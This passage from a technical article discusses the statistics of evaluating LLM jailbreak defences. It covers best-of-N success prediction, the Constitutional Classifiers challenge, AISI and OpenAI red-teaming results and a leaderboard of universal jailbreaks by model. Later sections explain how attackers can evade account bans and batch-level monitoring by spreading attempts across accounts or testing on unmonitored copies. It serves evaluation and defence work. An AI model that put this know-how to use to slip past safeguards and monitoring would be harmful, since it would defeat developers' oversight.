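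### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use a similar method that needs only yes-or-no results. They assume that success probabilities across goals follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They estimate both from the number of successes on each goal. For a large number of attempts, N, the predicted share of goals with at least one success is:

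1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. If the evaluator has already measured the share of goals with a success in n attempts, A(n), a simpler version usually works better:

A(N) = 1 − (1 − A(n)) × (n/N)^α

Suppose two attacks each succeed on 40% of goals within 100 attempts. If α is 0.3 for one and 0.1 for the other, the formula predicts success on about 70% and 52% of goals within 1,000 attempts.

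The ranking of two attacks can even change with the number of attempts. In a test on GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that made simple random changes to the text had a lower success rate than an attack called ADV-LLM with one attempt, but a higher one with 15. A modification that looks useless after one attempt per goal could therefore help an attacker who can make many, and the reverse is also possible.

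Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per goal to predict the results of 1,000. Their average error in predicting these results was 1.66 percentage points according to their abstract and 1.25 according to their introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. However, the beta distribution will not suit every set of goals. A beta distribution fitted to the Opus 4.5 success rates for one and ten attempts predicts a rate of about 85% for 100 attempts, well above the reported 63%.

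The method also needs some successes. In a simulation with 159 goals, Feng and colleagues found that 50 attempts per goal gave almost as good an estimate of α and β as 1,000, but the average success rate was about 9%. If every attempt fails, the best-fitting distribution puts every goal's success probability at zero, and the method predicts that all further attempts will fail.

### Which methods can compare two attacks

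An estimate can be good enough to gauge a risk but far too imprecise to compare two attacks. To detect a doubled success rate at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, the evaluator needs a relative error of about 17.5% for each attack, so 95% of estimates must fall within a factor of about 1.4 of the truth. The strictest accuracy in Yang and colleagues' averaged results is within a factor of about three.

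Under ideal conditions, splitting could detect a doubling of the success rate from one in a million with about 11,000 samples per attack, compared with about 23.5 million for plain sampling. In practice, bias may matter more than sampling error. If a method's estimates are always three times too high, the ratio between two attacks' success rates will still be correct. But if it overestimates the rarer event more, as the recombination method did, it will make an improvement look smaller than it is.

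| Method | What the evaluator needs | Works from yes-or-no answers alone | Use for comparing similar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilevel splitting | A graded score and a way to make small random changes to outcomes | No | Possible if both estimates have the same bias |
| Importance sampling | Control over sampling, the probabilities or graded scores behind the weights, and a signal to guide the search | No | Possible if the changed distribution covers both attacks' successes equally well |
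| Extreme-value forecast | Token probabilities, or many responses to each query | Yes, at a high cost | Poor, since it mainly separates very large differences |
| Best-of-N estimate | The number of successes on each goal | Yes | Useful for predicting which attack gains more from repetition, once both have some successes |

Therefore, an outside evaluator who sees only whether each attempt succeeded can use only the last two methods, and neither solves the problem of comparing two attacks that almost always fail. A developer with access to the model's internal scores has more options, but the evidence for splitting comes from models with at most four layers, and the evidence for Yang and colleagues' method comes from models with at most 2.6 billion parameters.

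None of these methods corrects a judge's mistakes. In the example where importance sampling worked well, a failure has a weight of about 1.1, compared with 0.00001 for a success. If the judge mistook one failure among the 1,000 samples for a success, the estimate would rise from 0.0001% to about 0.11%. Having people read every recorded success, as suggested earlier, is practical here because there are only about a hundred.

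## What does a long run of failed attacks say about a defence?

Developers often report that nobody broke a safeguard as evidence that it works. By the rule of three, a run of failures puts an upper limit on the success rate of the attacks that people tried, but not on the success rate of better attacks. The defence may be strong, or the attackers may have been too weak or had too little guidance to improve.

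A recent hacking test shows how much the result depends on the attacker. AISI spent five months building the test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which is its hardest so far. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all 12. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that the network had no human defenders and the models ran without their usual safeguards, so the test measured hacking ability, not the strength of a safeguard. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures alone would have made the network look far more secure than it was.

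### Telling a strong defence from a weak attack

Suppose an evaluator thinks a defence is equally likely to be strong or weak. A capable team would break a weak defence 90% of the time, an incapable team never would, and neither could break a strong one. If the evaluator gives the team a 50% chance of being capable, the team's failure raises the probability that the defence is strong from 50% to only 65%. If the evaluator is 95% sure that the team is capable, the same failure raises it to 87%. Further attempts by an incapable team would add no evidence, because they would fail whether the defence was strong or weak.

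The evaluator can learn whether a team is capable by having it attack a weakened version of the same defence. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) includes a simple version of this check, which ran 10,000 automatically generated attack prompts with and without classifiers that screen requests and responses. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% with the classifiers, so the lower rate cannot be due to prompts that never worked.

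OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar check on the best universal jailbreak found by an automated search. A universal jailbreak is a single attack that works on many prohibited requests. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the attack and 83.6% without it, so the attack barely affected the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time. After OpenAI added more protections, the rate fell to 0% "for this attack". That qualification matters because OpenAI had used the attack to decide what to fix. A fresh search for attacks would be a fairer test of the new safeguards.

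Breaking a weakened version of the defence shows that the team can attack and that the judge can recognise a success. To show that the team could also tell whether it was making progress against the full defence, the evaluator needs a record of how the attacks did on boundary test cases or a proxy target during the search.

| Weakened version | Measured progress during the search | What zero successes on the full defence suggest |
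|---|---|---|
| Team fails | None | Very little, since the attacks may be too weak |
| Team succeeds | None | The team can attack, but may have been searching blindly |
| Team succeeds | Steady gains that carry over | The defence resisted a working search, at least for that amount of effort |

OpenAI has also let AISI switch off selected protections during tests, which helps show which part of a defence stops an attack.

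A system that refuses everything would also block every attack. Maple and colleagues point out that a developer can train a system to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the underlying request is harmless. They recommend reading safety scores together with capability scores. Anthropic's first version of the classifiers had this problem to some extent, because it refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

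### The Constitutional Classifiers challenge

Anthropic tested that first version by inviting outsiders to attack it, offering rewards of up to $15,000. Over two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get detailed answers to ten prohibited questions with a single jailbreak, but none succeeded.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public challenge with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic reported that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline.

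The results are compatible with no change in the defence between the two tests, even though it may look weaker in the second. If people find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, 3,000 hours of searching will produce none about 44% of the time. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a success are also consistent with a rate of up to one per 1,000 hours.

These calculations assume a constant rate of discovery, but the challenge makes that doubtful. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, which was a poor guide to the last two, when four participants did. If each of the four had been equally likely to finish on any of the seven days, the chance of all four finishing in the last two would have been only about 0.7%. Participants had to work through the levels in turn, and they probably learned from their failures. Anthropic also announced cash prizes on the third day, which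 may have led participants to try harder.

The count of levels passed gives more information than a single pass or fail, but the count depends on whom Anthropic included. All 339 participants passed the first level, which suggests that the 339 leaves out people who passed none.

The meaning of a run of failures also depends on what counts as a success. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison criticised the earlier test for counting only universal jailbreaks, because an attack that worked on some of the questions would also have exposed a gap. Finding no universal jailbreak is therefore a much weaker result than finding no successful attack.

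Anthropic gives two reasons why the public challenge was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not act against users who repeatedly triggered them. The grader made some mistakes, but Anthropic estimates that rerunning it would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of submissions.

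### Hours, computing time and cost

Institutes now often describe robustness by the effort needed to break a system. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. It also reports vulnerabilities in every system the Institute had tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the Institute's red team, describes an increase in effort from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

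The effort needed to break a defence is a useful measure because it still distinguishes between defences that all eventually fail. But the time to a first success varies a lot by chance. If discoveries come at a constant rate and each model is timed in a single search, the times for two equally strong models would differ by a factor of 42 or more in about 5% of comparisons. Timing several independent teams would give a much better estimate. A single figure can also hide large differences within a system. Davies reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, while those for other harmful content took 10 minutes.

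The kind of effort also matters. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and then fixed what it found. According to the same system card, AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity misuse in every round of testing, often within hours. Its testers could see the exact policy wording, the reasoning of the program that monitors responses, and live feedback from the classifiers, none of which a real attacker would have. OpenAI worked to fix these jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

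OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also retests new models against jailbreaks found earlier, to check that old weaknesses have not returned. Both results are evidence of improvement against known attacks, but they don't show how long a team would need to find a new one, although OpenAI also ran new automated searches.

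### One set of attacks on several models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four models, run for the nonprofit FAR.AI in July 2026. The team combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an expert. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one of five dangerous domains.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
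|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 in each domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 in each domain |

The results for Grok and Gemini show that the attacks and the judge worked, so the zeros for the other two models are good evidence that they resist this set of attacks better. The zeros are much weaker evidence about other attacks, because Timm and colleagues left out every method that adapts to a model's responses. They also found no universal jailbreak of the earlier GPT-5.5, yet Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found one that worked on all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied.

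Many attacks could still work despite the zeros, even among random combinations of the same techniques. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of these combinations could be universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues estimate that there are more than 100 million valid combinations, so 300,000 of them could work.

The $14,200 figure also comes from the rule of three. It is a lower limit on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend much less. It also seems to assume that the attacker tests every candidate about 103 times. An attacker who screened candidates with eight attempts each would drop most of them early, and Timm and colleagues' formula would then give a limit closer to $1,100. They report $14,200 for both kinds of attacker.

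Judge errors affect a null result differently from a comparison, because only missed successes can explain a record of zero. On responses that people had labelled, the judge missed 23.6% of successes and wrongly passed 2.3% of failures. If those rates applied throughout, an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach a recorded rate of 75%. For biology, the judge missed a third of successes, so even an attack that always worked would have an average recorded rate of only 67%. This might help explain why random search found no universal jailbreaks for biology, even on Grok and Gemini. It can't be the whole explanation, because the judge passed ten expert-chosen biology attacks on an older version of Grok.

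We can't estimate what share of successful attacks the judge would miss on the most robust models, because after a second review the labelled responses from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 contained no successes.

### Attempts as the attacker's cost

An attacker who wants to improve an attack has the same measurement problem as an evaluator. Detecting a rise in success rate from 0.1% to 0.2% takes 23,500 attempts per version, so testing ten modifications against the same original would take about 260,000 attempts.

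Usage limits make it harder to carry out those attempts. The table compares the real target with a boundary test case. For illustration, it assumes a limit of 1,000 attempts per day and a ban after 100 failures, with every failure flagged.

| | Real target, 0.1% and 0.2% | Boundary test case, 50% and 67% |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts for one comparison | 47,000 | 274 |
| Time needed at 1,000 attempts per day | 47 days | Less than a day |
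| Flagged failures | About 46,900 | About 114 |
| Accounts needed | About 470 | 2 |

If a developer makes the safeguard ten times harder to beat and bans accounts after a tenth as many failures, the attacker needs about a hundred times as many accounts. But both measures lose much of their effect if the attacker can measure progress on boundary cases or on a copy of the defence that the developer doesn't monitor.

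The formula also overstates how many attempts an attacker needs if they don't require scientific standards of evidence. With a significance level of 20% and a power of 50%, the comparison on the real target takes about 4,900 attempts per version. The attacker will keep more useless modifications and miss more good ones, but may accept that.

### Monitoring many requests together

A filter that examines each request separately cannot detect that thousands of failures are part of one search. Davies and colleagues conclude that their method is hard to stop in individual interactions, but that developing the attack sets off many flags. They recommend adding batch-level monitoring, which looks for patterns across many requests.

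The statistics favour the defender. Suppose the filter flags 0.1% of ordinary requests, so a batch of 1,000 has one flag on average. If the developer investigates any batch with six or more flags, only about 0.06% of ordinary batches will qualify. The rule will almost always catch a batch that also contains 20 flagged attempts from an attacker. It would also produce about 590 false alarms per million ordinary batches, which the developer would have to investigate without punishing innocent users. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" because researchers who defend systems may make similar requests.

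An attacker can respond by spreading attempts over many accounts. If 100 accounts share the 20 flagged attempts, most will have no flags and hardly any will have more than one or two. The calculation above then applies only if the developer can recognise that requests from different accounts belong together.

There is good evidence that automated attempts are cheap. The Indian Express article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how AISI's team sent thousands of automated prompts to a model that had refused, until it complied. Anthropic's challenge drew about 80 chats per hour of effort. At a hypothetical price of ten cents per attempt, 47,000 attempts would cost $4,700, which many attackers could afford.

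The evidence that monitoring hinders a long search for a successful attack is mostly indirect. OpenAI reviews, restricts and bans accounts that reach certain risk thresholds, and says that Astra's safeguards make better use of context from several conversations. These measures should make such a search harder, but the main published tests don't show by how much. Anthropic left monitoring out of its challenge, and OpenAI switched off some enforcement for AISI's earlier tests. A direct test would give one team the product with full enforcement and a comparable team the same product without it, then compare the accounts, time and money each needed.

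### What a report of no successes should include

In an invented example, an evaluator tries the final version of an attack 20 times on each of 200 requests and records no successes.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Test cases | 200 prohibited requests in one domain, chosen before the attack was developed |
| Attempts | 4,000 with the final attack, plus 30,000 during development |
| Judge | Found 90 of 100 known successes, taken from a weakened version of the defence |
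| Upper limit on the success rate | 0.083% of attempts if they are independent, or 1.7% of requests if the defence always gives the same answer |
| Access and enforcement | Normal product access, no view of internal scores, account bans switched off |
| Effort | Two experts for 60 hours each, and $3,000 in model fees |
| Measured progress | Success on fixed boundary cases rose from 20% to 60%, then stopped rising for the last 30 hours |
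| Check on a weakened defence | The same team broke it within two hours |
| Harmless requests | The system refused 3 of 1,000 |

The upper limits are the usual 3/n divided by 0.9, because the judge misses a tenth of successes. They apply only to this attack and to requests like these. The rows on progress and the weakened defence help readers judge whether the team could have found a better attack.

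A report can include all of this without publishing the attacks. Maple and colleagues withhold their prompts and code but keep the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. Timm and colleagues offer an unredacted version of their report to governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers.
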